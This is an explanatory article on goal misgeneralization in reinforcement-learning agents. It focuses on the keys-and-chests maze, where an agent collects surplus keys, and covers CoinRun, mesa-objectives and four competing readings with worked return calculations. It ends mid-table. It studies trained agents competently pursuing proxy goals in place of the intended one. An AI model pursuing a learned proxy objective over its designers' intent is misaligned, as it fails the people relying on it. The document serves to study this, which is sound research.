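# Wrong Subgoals in Trained Agents: Misgeneralized Goal or Bad Plan?

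## What do "goal", "subgoal" and "capability" mean when a trained agent fails?

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained system keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers intended. Many of the clearest examples come from small video games, where researchers train an agent on one sort of layout and test it on another. In one game, the agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in mazes with more chests than keys, then tested it in mazes with more keys than chests. The agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

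The agent may want keys for their own sake, or it may want chests, as its designers hoped, but pursue them badly. A designer who thinks the agent values keys will try to change its values, while one who thinks it plans badly will work on its planning. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, partly because the usual way of distinguishing a wrong goal from a lack of skill works best on simpler games than this one.

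### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy: for every state, a probability for each possible action. In the experiments that matter here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters so that the rewards add up to more. The quantity that training tries to increase is the return, which at time $t$ is

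$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where each $R$ is the reward at one step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Langosco and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999. At that value, putting off a chest by 100 steps costs the agent about a tenth of what the chest is worth, so a detour for a useless key does lower the return, but not by much.

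Their agent is an actor-critic network with two outputs. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates value, the return expected from the current state. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the actor learns from the critic's estimates.

*Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows the standard convention that an agent's goal is to maximize the total reward it receives over time. This definition describes what training aims at, but it is much less useful for describing the trained agent, because reward no longer shapes the policy once training stops. The network maps observations to actions, and whether those actions still bring in reward depends on how closely the new conditions resemble those in training.

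*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes the change of conditions as a shift from a training distribution over mazes to a deployment distribution. In its simplest example, a mouse earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of the maze. "Go to the corner" is then a proxy goal, because it leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but not elsewhere. When the cheese is in the corner, every policy that is best for reaching the corner is also best for reaching the cheese, so the reward does not favour either goal. A maze with the cheese somewhere else is a distinguishing maze, because a mouse that heads for the corner scores worse there than one that heads for the cheese. If distinguishing mazes are rare or absent in training, a corner-seeking mouse can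 look nearly perfect until deployment.

### CoinRun, the clear case

An agent can do badly in new conditions in two quite different ways. It may stop acting competently towards anything at all: it gets stuck or moves at random. That is capability misgeneralization. Or it may go on acting competently while it pursues something other than the intended goal, which is goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues put the informal test for the latter in terms of reward: the agent scores poorly because it still acts capably, yet appears to optimize a different reward from the one in training. (They also give a formal version, which counts as only semi-formal in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) because it leaves "low reward" undefined.)

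Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a side-scrolling game. The agent starts at the left of an obstacle course and must dodge enemies and hazards to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In training, the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the experimenters moved it to a random reachable spot. The agent ran the course as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end.

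In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and added a control in which the coin was invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward as it did when the coin was visible, which suggests that it collected coins only when it happened to run into them. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but their agent missed the coin less often than a policy blind to coins would have, so the coin may have had some influence on it. The main finding holds either way. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training courses greatly reduced the failure.

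Langosco and colleagues also produced a capability failure in the same game. In their conference slides, they change the contrast of the image the agent sees, and its skills fail to carry over. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a three-dimensional world, where an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. The agent got stuck near the top of the map when its view was flipped upside down. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered expertly around the obstacles, but it kept incurring penalties by following the partner.

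Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of a task in given conditions if it would need only a little further tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. They call this definition provisional. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, they also require that the agent be capable of achieving the *intended* goal in the new conditions, a requirement missing from Langosco and colleagues' definition. On this view, an agent that could not have achieved the intended goal has a capability problem, whatever other goal it seems to pursue. The requirement changes little for CoinRun, because an agent that can run, jump and dodge through the whole course can presumably learn to stop at a coin. For keys and chests, it raises the question of whether working out how many keys are worth fetching is itself a capability the agent must have.

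Even in CoinRun, identifying which wrong goal the agent has takes extra work, because "run right" and "run to the wall" both fit the basic result. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues built courses with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran on through it every time. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates value, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the part that acts had learned different proxies, and neither proxy was the coin.

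### Why a key is harder to judge than a coin

CoinRun helps distinguish a misgeneralized goal from a bad plan because running right is not a step towards a coin that the agent has already passed. The agent starts at the left, so a moved coin often lies somewhere along its route, and until the agent reaches it, a coin-seeker would also run right. Once the agent has passed the coin, each step to the right takes it further from the only reward in the game. It gains nothing by leaving the coin for later, since touching it would have ended the episode. One could still argue that the agent wants the coin and believes that coins are always at the end of the course, but anyone who argues this has to explain why the coin it just passed made so little difference to its behaviour.

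In CoinRun the wrong target competes with the right one, but in keys and chests the agent needs keys to open chests and collects too many. Even an agent that cares only about chests will go out of its way to fetch keys, so in a maze with three chests, an observer can't tell from its first three keys whether it values keys or chests. Only a surplus key, meaning one more than the agent needs for the remaining chests, is useless for the intended goal. Picking up a surplus key is still ambiguous, because an agent that wants chests but follows a crude plan ("take every key, then see to the chests") would do the same.

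### Ends, means and the levels between them

A terminal goal is an outcome that an agent pursues for its own sake. A subgoal, or instrumental goal, is an outcome that an agent pursues because it helps the agent reach another goal. The same outcome can be both. For example, an agent could value keys for themselves and also use them to open chests.

Most tasks of any length break down into a goal hierarchy, an ordering of ends and means. The one for keys and chests has four levels:

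1. open chests, which is what the reward pays for;
2. get keys, because a chest will not open without one;
3. reach a particular square, because that is where a key or a chest lies;
4. move up, down, left or right.

Each level serves the one above it. Getting keys is a means to a higher goal, but it is also the end that an agent serves by moving to the square where a key lies. Langosco and colleagues therefore put keys and chests under a separate heading, "instrumental goals", rather than with the direction and location proxies of their other games.

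This hierarchy describes the *task*. A person who thinks about the game will break it down this way, but nothing guarantees that the trained network does. The network might contain something that corresponds to "get keys because of chests", or it might equally contain a set of entangled reactions that happened to earn a high return in training and that no one could sort into four levels.

### Why the learned objective can differ from the one in training

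Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, separate what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. Their homely example is a bottle cap. People have optimized bottle caps to keep water in, but the cap itself is not trying to do anything. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible actions or plans and picks those that score well on some objective represented inside it. When training produces a network of that sort, there are two objectives to keep apart: the base objective, by which training judges the network, and the network's own, which they call the mesa-objective. They write the relation between the two as

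$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

In the left-hand formula, training selects the parameters $\theta$ whose policy $\pi_\theta$ scores best on the base objective. In the right-hand formula, the network arrives at this policy by maximizing its own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Training evaluates only behaviour, so it does not rule out any learned objective that leads to good enough behaviour in training.

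One of their toy cases has the same structure as the key and chest example. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and the base objective depends only on the lamp. An agent that values lamplight and one that values button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The training data contain a clue about which one matters, since the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. But training selects on behavior, and both agents behave the same way, so the clue may not help.

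The formula rests on Hubinger and colleagues' assumption that the network computes the *best* policy for its own objective. Strange behaviour must then come from a strange objective, but if the agent plans imperfectly, the same behaviour could come from the right objective and a bad plan. This possibility is the one in dispute for an agent that collects too many keys. Hubinger and colleagues mention it but set it aside when they classify the ways a learned objective can go wrong.

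An agent can misgeneralize a goal without searching internally. Langosco and colleagues say this explicitly, and add that their experiments do not demonstrate internal search. Their network has no memory and receives one frame at a time, so it would have to do any planning in a single pass from image to action. Shah and colleagues' definition requires only that the agent's behaviour be consistent with some goal, not that the network represent that goal or have anything like a desire for it.

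Talk of goals can still be useful on these terms. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, with only one object in each maze. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects, where the agents had to choose between objects for the first time. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach first more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of held-out pairs, and making them did not require finding a search process inside the network.

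"The agent wants keys" can mean that key-seeking summarizes the agent's behavior well across many mazes, or that some part of the network ranks outcomes by the keys they contain. Watching the agent play provides good evidence about its behavior but much weaker evidence about whether the network contains such a ranking.

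## What did the agent trained on keys and chests do?

Nearly everything known about the key-collecting agent comes from watching it play. Langosco and colleagues describe its behaviour in a few sentences and some videos, with almost no numbers. The game predates their experiment, and the person who came up with it had asked for a stricter test than the one they reported.

### The proposal

Matthew Barnett proposed the game in 2019, according to *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first public version of the 2022 paper. A few days earlier, Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, had suggested deliberately training a network that searches internally for ways to meet its own objective, so that researchers could study it. Barnett wanted a minimal game in which such a network might end up with the wrong objective.

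In his version, the agent walks around a grid with walls. It automatically picks up any key it steps onto, and it can carry any number of them. Any key opens any chest. If the agent steps onto a chest without a key, nothing happens and it can keep walking. As in the later experiment, the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest it opens uses up a key.

Barnett changes which object is scarce between training and test. In training, chests far outnumber keys. The agent has little reason to look for chests, because it will nearly always run into one on the way to the next key. He therefore hoped it would settle on the simpler aim of collecting keys. He also suggested limiting the length of training episodes so that the agent would hardly ever run out of keys to fetch. At test, keys outnumber chests, and he expected an agent that pursued keys to spend all its time on them and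 earn no reward. He compared this to the human craving for calories, which helped our ancestors when food was scarce and can harm people now that it isn't.

Barnett also proposed testing the agent in a maze much larger than any it had seen in training. If it navigated easily and collected plenty of keys but opened few or no chests, that would be convincing evidence that it was competent and misaligned. To strengthen the evidence, he suggested comparing it with two hand-coded agents, one that followed the best possible policy for collecting keys and one that did the same for opening chests. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, he would be confident that it had learned the wrong objective.

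This comparison is useful because the agent picks up keys whether or not it needs them. If a key lies in the corridor leading to a chest, even an agent whose only goal is to open chests will pick it up on the way. A count of surplus keys therefore means little unless we know how many a perfect chest-opener would have picked up in the same maze. Similarly, chests open on contact, so an agent whose only goal is to collect keys will open some by accident.

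One reader of the proposal predicted that the result would depend on how much of the maze the agent could see. An agent that saw the whole maze could more easily learn to alternate between going to the nearest key and going to the nearest chest. That policy works just as well when keys are plentiful, so the agent would pass the test. An agent that saw only the five-by-five patch of squares around it would have to explore. In training, it would do well to grab any key that came into view, because it would use that key on a chest before it reached another one. (The reader assumed that the training mazes never let the agent reach two keys without seeing a chest in between.) At test, this agent would probably keep picking up the keys in view and not look for chests, though it would still open a chest if it saw one. The reader thought both versions were worth running, and noted that the agent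 with the narrow view would need a memory of where it had been.

### The mazes and the training

Langosco and colleagues built their version from Heist, a game in Procgen, which is a benchmark of arcade-style games with automatically generated layouts. In the original Heist, the player collects keys scattered around a maze to open a network of coloured locks and steal the gem behind them. They replaced this task with one that uses keys and chests and follows Barnett's essential rules.

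The training mazes contain twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reverse that ratio. In training, there is a chest for every key, so the agent has no surplus keys to learn to leave alone. In the test mazes, half the keys are surplus from the start.

The agent receives the game screen as an image, which is processed by a convolutional network, a network that looks for the same local patterns all over an image. Its output goes to the actor and the critic. The design comes from an existing network called IMPALA, without the recurrent part that would have given the agent a memory. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is carrying. Because the agent has no memory, this display is almost its only information about how many keys it holds.

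The researchers trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method in which the agent plays for a while and the algorithm then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic predicted. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million steps, an average of about 2,000 steps per maze, and took roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor. The CoinRun agents were trained with the same method and settings, so differences in how the agents learned don't complicate the interpretation of the keys-and-chests result.

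### What they saw

In the mazes with many keys, the agent collected all of them before it opened the last chest, though it needed only half. It made detours to reach keys that were not on its route to a chest.

Koch and colleagues describe the order of events a little differently in a figure caption, where the agent collects all the keys "before opening any remaining chests". Under the first description, a single chest might be left by the time the agent has every key, while under the caption there might be several. The agent could have opened some chests along the way under either description, and neither specifies how many.

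The agent also occasionally headed for the keys displayed in its own inventory, in the corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while one or more chests stayed shut. It already had those keys, and the display is not part of the maze. This is the only behaviour Langosco and colleagues describe that certainly kept the agent from opening chests. Because chests were scarce, the agent probably carried more keys at once than it usually had in training, so the display may have looked unfamiliar.

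Langosco and colleagues describe the learned objective as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". They say this strategy earns a high reward where chests are plentiful, because the agent can focus on finding keys.

Koch and colleagues define an objective using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it will do. They rule out empty goals, such as "do exactly what this policy does", which would fit any behaviour. By that standard, "sometimes visiting chests" is a weak part of the description, because it doesn't indicate when the agent will visit one. The caption goes further by describing the agent as valuing keys more than chests. But the order in which an agent does two things is poor evidence of which it values more, especially when it can't do the second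 without the first.

A reader called adamShimi raised a similar doubt as soon as the results came out. He commented on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the post in which two of the researchers announced the experiments, and suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" as another description. He asked whether the agent, when it didn't get stuck on its inventory, went on to open every chest. His description predicts that it would, whereas an agent that only sometimes visits chests might well leave a few shut. Nobody answered him in the thread, and the 2022 paper doesn't settle the matter either.

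### Did the extra keys cost the agent anything?

If the agent opens every chest before the episode ends, collecting all the keys first costs it nothing in total reward. It gets the same number of chests, only later. Only the *discounted* return falls, as Langosco and colleagues point out. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, a chest opened at step $t$ contributes in proportion to $\gamma^{t}$, and a detour of $d$ steps reduces this to $\gamma^{t+d}$, so the fraction lost is

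$$1 - \gamma^{d}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$ and a detour of 200 steps, the agent loses about 18% of the value of each chest it puts off. If there are four chests and the agent opens three before the detour, only the last one loses value, and the total return falls by less than 5%. If it leaves all four until after the detour, the total return falls by about 18%. So it would help to know how many chests were still shut when the agent picked up its last key.

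Langosco and colleagues give one piece of quantitative evidence, an appendix graph of the agent's average return during training. According to its caption, the reward is much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. This could mean that the agent left many chests unopened, or that the test mazes had fewer chests it could open. The most an agent can open is the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller, and that maximum may differ between training and test. Langosco and colleagues give the ratio of keys to chests but not the numbers, and a designer can reverse a ratio in several ways. The figures below are invented to show how the maximum depends on which way the designer chooses. Each row starts from the same training maze, with 4 keys and 8 chests.

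| What stays the same at test | Test maze | Most chests an agent can open in training | Most chests an agent can open at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of objects | 8 keys, 4 chests | 4 | 4 |
| Number of keys | 4 keys, 2 chests | 4 | 2 |
| Number of chests | 16 keys, 8 chests | 4 | 8 |

In the first case, a much lower return at test would mean that the agent was leaving chests shut or, if the graph shows discounted return, taking far longer to reach them. In the third, it would be even stronger evidence of this, since twice as many chests were available. But in the second case, a perfect player's reward would also drop by half, so we could learn almost nothing from the graph about what the agent wants or how well it plans.

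The missing numbers also make it unclear whether this experiment meets the researchers' own definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires the agent to get a *low reward* in the new conditions. The CoinRun agent clearly does, because it runs past the coin, its only source of reward. But if the agent with the keys opened every chest in time, it earned the maximum total reward, and only the discounting makes its performance look worse. The episodes it spent chasing its inventory would still count as failures. Langosco and colleagues say these happened occasionally but don't say how often.

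### What they did not measure

Neither version of the paper reports how many surplus keys the agent picked up or the share of test mazes in which it collected every key. The videos show what the agent can do, but not how often it does it, because they cover only a handful of chosen episodes.

Neither version includes Barnett's two hand-coded agents. If Langosco and colleagues had included them, the result might have been mixed. The trained agent takes all the keys, as the key collector would. If it also opens all the chests, it matches the chest-opener on chests, and which agent it resembles more overall would depend on how much weight each count gets. Comparing routes would have been more informative. An optimal chest-opener would stop going out of its way for keys once it had enough for the remaining chests, so each later detour by the trained agent would measurably depart from the chest-opener's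 behavior.

The researchers also did not report a test in much larger mazes, or say whether the agent could see the whole maze. Without knowing what the agent could see, we can't tell whether the reader's 2019 prediction was right. If the agent saw the whole maze, it collected surplus keys in the conditions where he thought it would most easily learn to alternate between keys and chests. If it saw only its surroundings, it had to search without any memory of where it had been, so taking every key in view was a sensible habit to learn.

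They examined CoinRun much more thoroughly, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place during training and comparing the critic's value estimates with the actor's behavior. They report no equivalent for keys and chests, such as adding a few mazes with surplus keys to the training set or checking whether the critic's estimate rises when the agent picks up a key it can't use. Rohin Shah's response to the announcement fits this difference. Shah, who later co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, singled out CoinRun as the case where it was particularly clear that the skills had carried over and the objective had not. Of the keys-and-chests agent he wrote only that it would "collect too many keys" once keys became common.

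Langosco and colleagues also saw a milder failure than Barnett expected. He thought the agent would collect keys for the whole episode and earn nothing. Their agent did open chests, and in most of the behavior they describe, it may only have opened some of them late.

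## Which explanations fit what it did?

At least four explanations fit an agent that goes out of its way for keys it can't use. It may value keys for themselves. It may value only chests but follow a poor plan for opening them. It may value only chests but act as if keys were still scarce. Or it may have no goal in any useful sense, and react to keys as it was trained to. Langosco and colleagues prefer to say that the agent has learned to pursue keys, but they allow that other objectives could explain what their agents did. They only needed to show that a plausible proxy goal exists.

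### Four readings

On the end reading, the agent values keys for themselves, either alone or alongside chests. Langosco and colleagues give a version of this reading when they say the agent collects as many keys as it can, "while sometimes visiting chests". The view that it values only keys is hard to defend. Such an agent would have no reason to go to a chest once it held every key, yet the trained agent seems to have opened its last chest at just that point. It's more plausible that the agent values both. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who rebuilt the game for their own experiments, write this mixed goal as a reward of $1-\eta$ for each key and $\eta$ for each chest, where $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. The smaller $\eta$ is, the longer the detours the agent should make for keys, and if $\eta$ is small enough, it should collect more keys than there are chests within reach.

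The end reading is attractive because it needs only one odd fact about the agent, that its values are off, and treats everything else it does as competent. The values can also be off by degrees. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it and shields protected it. Its training episodes were so short that monsters were almost always around, and when it later outlived the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They describe a spectrum of goals that fit the training, from preferring shields only while there are monsters to preferring them always, and place their agent somewhere in the middle. An agent could value keys to any degree in the same way.

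On the plan reading, the agent values only chests but follows a poor plan, such as taking all the keys first. The commenter adamShimi's suggestion, that the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests, is close to this. (Strictly, his wording gives an order of events and no motive, so an agent that valued both keys and chests could fit it too.)

Taking several keys before opening a chest is often the right thing to do, which makes the plan reading more credible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that an agent that cares only about chests should make a short detour for extra keys if that speeds up the later chests enough. Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with keys one and two squares to its left and chests one and two squares to its right. A chest is worth 1, and with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward on move $d$ counts for $0.9^{d-1}$. If the agent takes both keys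 first, it opens the chests on moves 5 and 6, for a return of about 1.25. If it takes one key at a time, it opens them on moves 3 and 10, for a return of about 1.20, so taking both keys first is the better plan. On the plan reading, the trained agent has a reasonable habit and extends it to mazes where the extra keys have no chests to open.

Any plan this agent has must work from the current image alone, because a network without memory can't decide to gather keys now and remember later that chests come next. The rule "if there is a key left in the maze, go to it, and otherwise go to a chest" works this way, since the keys still on the screen show which stage the agent has reached.

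On the belief reading, the agent again values only chests, but it acts as if keys were still scarce. In training, every key could open a chest, and the supply of keys limited how much reward the agent could earn. If it carries this assumption into the test mazes, each detour makes sense given that belief. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an everyday example with the same structure. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them because she believes they are healthy. An assistant that sees only her choice can't tell which, but it ought to know, because it should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them and look for healthier ice cream if she eats them for her health.

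Correcting the key collector's belief about how many keys it needs should stop its detours if it wants only chests, but make no difference if it wants keys. The belief explanation is awkward for Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the game, because the agent's input gives the position of every remaining key and chest, which already shows that keys are plentiful. "Belief" would then have to mean an assumption built into the network's reactions that this evidence doesn't change, which is a weaker sense of the word than the one that applies to Alice's beliefs about vegetables.

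On the reflex reading, the agent has no goal that could be wrong. Moving towards a key tended to lead to reward during training, so training strengthened that response, and the agent also moves towards surplus keys because they look exactly like useful ones. This reading assumes the least about what goes on inside the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes possibly related behaviour in a language-model agent, which picked up a useless key in 17% of its runs, perhaps because it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

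Langosco and colleagues have a formal test to tell a reflex from a goal. They compare how probable a path is if it comes from something pursuing one of a set of goals (an "agent") with how probable it is if it comes from something following a fixed rule of reaction (a "device"). By their definition, a failure is goal misgeneralization only if the path is more probable for an agent. But they ran this test on paths they had generated for a simple grid, not on the key collector's paths, so even by their own standard, the key collector's behavior could still be a reflex.

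### The inventory is a different kind of mistake

The agent's strangest behaviour is that it occasionally tries to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. This is weak evidence for the end reading, even though it looks like an obsession with keys, because an agent that values keys gains nothing by walking towards keys it already holds. An agent that wants chests gains nothing either, whether it plans badly or believes that keys are scarce. None of the readings about goals predicts this behaviour unless we add a perceptual error, in which the network mistakes a picture of a key in the corner of the screen for a key in the maze.

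All of the explanations can account for the episode once we add the error. An agent whose goal is keys goes to the corner because it seems to offer another key. An agent following the rule "all keys first" goes there because one key seems to be left, and it never gets to the chests because it never finishes the first stage. An agent that treats keys as scarce would also try to collect this one. The reflex explanation fits best, since it proposes that the agent responds to anything that looks like a key, but it doesn't explain why the agent made this mistake only occasionally, even though the display was there whenever it carried a key.

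So the episode is better evidence about the network's perception than about its goal. A perceptual error also probably isn't the root of the wider problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues put held keys and keys on the floor in separate layers of the agent's input. Agents trained the ordinary way, with few or no surplus-key mazes, still scored well by the proxy goal and worse than they should have by the real one. But that result doesn't show that the agents pursued keys as an end, because the proxy goal rewards keys and chests alike. An agent that took all the keys and then turned to the chests would also score well on it.

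### One path, several explanations

A small example shows how little we can learn from a single path. The agent stands in a corridor holding one key. The only chest is two squares to its right. Two more keys that it doesn't need lie three and four squares to its left.

```
 key   key    .     .   agent   .   chest
 -4    -3    -2    -1     0    +1    +2
```

The discount factor is 0.9 again, and the chest is worth 1. If the agent goes right, it opens the chest on its second move and earns 0.90. If it goes left for both keys and then comes back, it opens the chest on its tenth move and earns $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. An agent that plans well and whose only goal is to open chests goes right.

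Now suppose that each key is also worth $w$ to the agent. If it opens the chest first, it can still go back for the keys, and reaches them on moves 7 and 8. If it takes the keys first, it reaches them on moves 3 and 4. The two returns are

$$\text{chest first: } 0.9 + (0.9^6 + 0.9^7)\,w \approx 0.900 + 1.010\,w$$

$$\text{keys first: } 0.9^9 + (0.9^2 + 0.9^3)\,w \approx 0.387 + 1.539\,w$$

Keys first becomes the better choice once $w$ exceeds about 0.97. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' notation, that means an $\eta$ below about 0.51.

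Suppose we watch the agent go left, take both keys, return and open the chest. This is the best path for an agent that values a key about as much as a chest, or more. An agent that values only chests and follows the rule "keys first" would make all the same moves.

The belief reading can also explain the trip to the left. Suppose the agent values only chests but acts as if three more of them lay just beyond the keys, five, six and seven squares to its left. It expects to open these on moves 5, 6 and 7, for a return of about 1.78. If it opened the real chest first, it would expect to open two of the imagined ones on moves 9 and 10, for a total of about 1.72, so it goes left. The reflex reading can explain the trip without any calculation of returns, provided that two keys on one side influence the network's move more than one chest on the other.

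The threshold of 0.97 comes mostly from the layout, not the discount factor. Taking the keys first delays one chest by eight moves, while opening the chest first delays two keys by four moves each. The total delay is the same, so the agent should go left only if a key is worth at least about as much as a chest. If the chest were four squares away instead of two, opening it first would delay each key by eight moves, and the threshold would fall to about 0.47.

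So even if we knew that the end reading was right, we could infer from this path only that $w$ is above 0.97. It could be 1 or 50. An observer who infers the agent's values from its path through one corridor faces the same difficulty as an assistant that Shah and colleagues describe. The assistant learns a user's taste in flights from her bookings by searching for weights on price, stops and night travel that reproduce her choices. Many sets of weights do, and the set it happens to pick implies that she likes expensive flights at night. When given a new list of flights, it books the worst one.

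### If the last chest ends the game

The calculation assumes that the agent can go back for the keys after it has opened the chest. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version it couldn't. There an episode ends as soon as the agent has opened as many chests as the maze allows, or after 128 steps. Opening the chest first then earns 0.90 and nothing more, because the agent loses its chance at the keys. For any discount factor $\gamma$, the value a key must have before it pays to go left is

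$$w^* = \frac{1+\gamma^4}{\gamma(1+\gamma)} \ \text{ if play continues,} \qquad w^* = \frac{1-\gamma^8}{\gamma(1+\gamma)} \ \text{ if the last chest ends it.}$$

| Discount factor | Play continues after the last chest | The last chest ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 0.999, as in Langosco and colleagues' training | 1.00 | 0.004 |

With the discount factor that Langosco and colleagues used, and an episode that ends with the last chest, an agent should fetch both surplus keys first even if a key is worth only one 250th of a chest to it (the bottom right figure). Waiting reduces the chest's discounted value by almost nothing, while opening the chest first ends the episode before the agent can collect the keys.

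This also suggests that an agent with a faint liking for keys would open most chests whenever that was convenient, but leave the last one shut until it had collected every key. Langosco and colleagues describe this order in their main account of the agent, though their figure caption doesn't quite match it. They don't say in their description of the game what ends an episode. If opening the last chest does, the idea that the agent values keys as an end needs much weaker assumptions than it first seems to. Otherwise, the agent would have to value a key about as much as a chest, at least in a layout like the corridor.

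Marklund and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in a model with three states. The real goal gives a large reward, but after reaching it the agent usually has to wait a long time before it can try again. To get there it must pass through a stepping stone, where it can stay as long as it likes but gets a reward of -1 for each step. If a faulty reward function gives even a twentieth of the large reward for standing on the stepping stone, and the wait is long enough, the best policy under that function is to stand there forever, and no policy does worse under the true reward. They are concerned with reward functions that people get wrong, or that a system learns wrongly from people's choices, whereas the reward in keys and chests was correct. But the arithmetic is the same if the mistake is in the goal an agent has learned, so a small value placed on a means can take over the agent's behaviour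 when the means is much easier to get than the end.

### What would each reading predict in other mazes?

If one path fits every reading, the next step is to change the maze. The table gives predictions for four changes to the corridor, again with a discount factor of 0.9 and assuming that play continues after the last chest. These predictions require a specific version of each reading. Under the end reading, the agent values a key as much as a chest. Under the plan reading, it follows "all keys first" as a fixed rule. Under the belief reading, it acts as if three more chests lay just beyond the keys. Under the reflex reading, keys and chests both attract it, more strongly the closer they are.

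| Change to the corridor | End reading | Plan reading | Belief reading | Reflex reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chests | Takes both keys | Takes both keys | Takes both keys | Takes both keys |
| Chest right next to the agent | Opens the chest, then takes the keys | Takes the keys, then opens the chest | Opens the chest, then takes the keys | Opens the chest, then takes the keys |
| Surplus keys 20 and 21 squares away | Opens the chest, then fetches the keys | Fetches the keys, then opens the chest | Opens the chest, then fetches the keys | Opens the chest, then goes for the keys if it can see them |
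| Only five moves, with a visible clock | Takes the keys and leaves the chest | Takes the keys and runs out of time | Opens the chest | Takes the keys |

Removing the chests is the most obvious test but the least informative, because all four readings predict that the agent will still collect keys it can't use. Only a refusal to collect them would be informative, because it would count against all four. What the agent does after it has both keys might help a little. An agent that expects more chests has a reason to keep looking, while one that only likes keys has no reason to go anywhere. But this wouldn't help in a maze the agent can see all of, because it would have nowhere left to look.

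The adjacent chest and the distant keys can both help identify an agent that follows "keys first" as a fixed rule. With the chest one square away, a key would have to be worth nearly two chests before an agent that values both should pass the chest by. The distant keys are a stronger test because a key would have to be worth about ten chests. An agent that walks 20 squares for a surplus key, when it already holds a key for a chest two squares away, either values keys vastly more than chests or follows a rule that ignores distance.

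The adjacent chest is a useful test only if the game continues after the last chest, which an experimenter could arrange. If opening that chest ends the episode, an agent that values keys and chests equally should collect the keys before opening even an adjacent chest, so the end and plan readings again make the same prediction. With the distant keys, the predictions still differ at a discount factor of 0.9, because such an agent would earn only about 0.27 by fetching the keys first, against 0.90 for opening the chest alone. At 0.999, the distance hardly matters, and the agent would fetch the keys first.

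The time limit is meant to force a choice, since five moves are enough for the chest or the two keys but not for both. It singles out the belief reading, because an agent that wants chests, and can see that it has time for only one, does best to open the real one. But this works only if the agent can tell how much time is left. The input in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' game has five layers, showing the walls, the mouse (their agent), the chests, the keys and the inventory. None shows the time left, and a network without memory can't count its own moves. To such an agent the short episode would look exactly like the ordinary corridor, so it would go left as before on every reading. The experimenter would have to add a clock and train the agent with it.

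None of the four mazes can separate the end and reflex readings. A network that responds about equally to keys and chests, and more strongly when they are close, makes the same choices as an agent that values both and discounts the future. The plan and reflex readings differ in the table only because of the kind of reflex assumed there. A network that responded to any visible key before any chest would be following the "all keys first" rule, and no maze could separate the two readings. The end and belief readings differ only in their predictions about the clock, so they can't be told apart in an agent without one. And if the agent has no fixed rule but misjudges how many keys it needs each time, a bad plan and a false belief are nearly the same. To tell such pairs apart, researchers would have to change what the agent has learned about keys or examine the network itself.

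## How does the verdict change with the level of the goal hierarchy?

Whether the key collector has a wrong goal or a bad plan depends partly on which level of the goal hierarchy we call "the goal". This is because we judge a plan by the end it is meant to serve, but a goal by comparing it with what the designers wanted.

### One detour at four levels

Suppose an agent already holds a key for the only chest in the maze, but first walks away from it to fetch two more keys it can't use.

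| What we call "the goal" | How well the agent serves it | Verdict on the detour |
|---|---|---|
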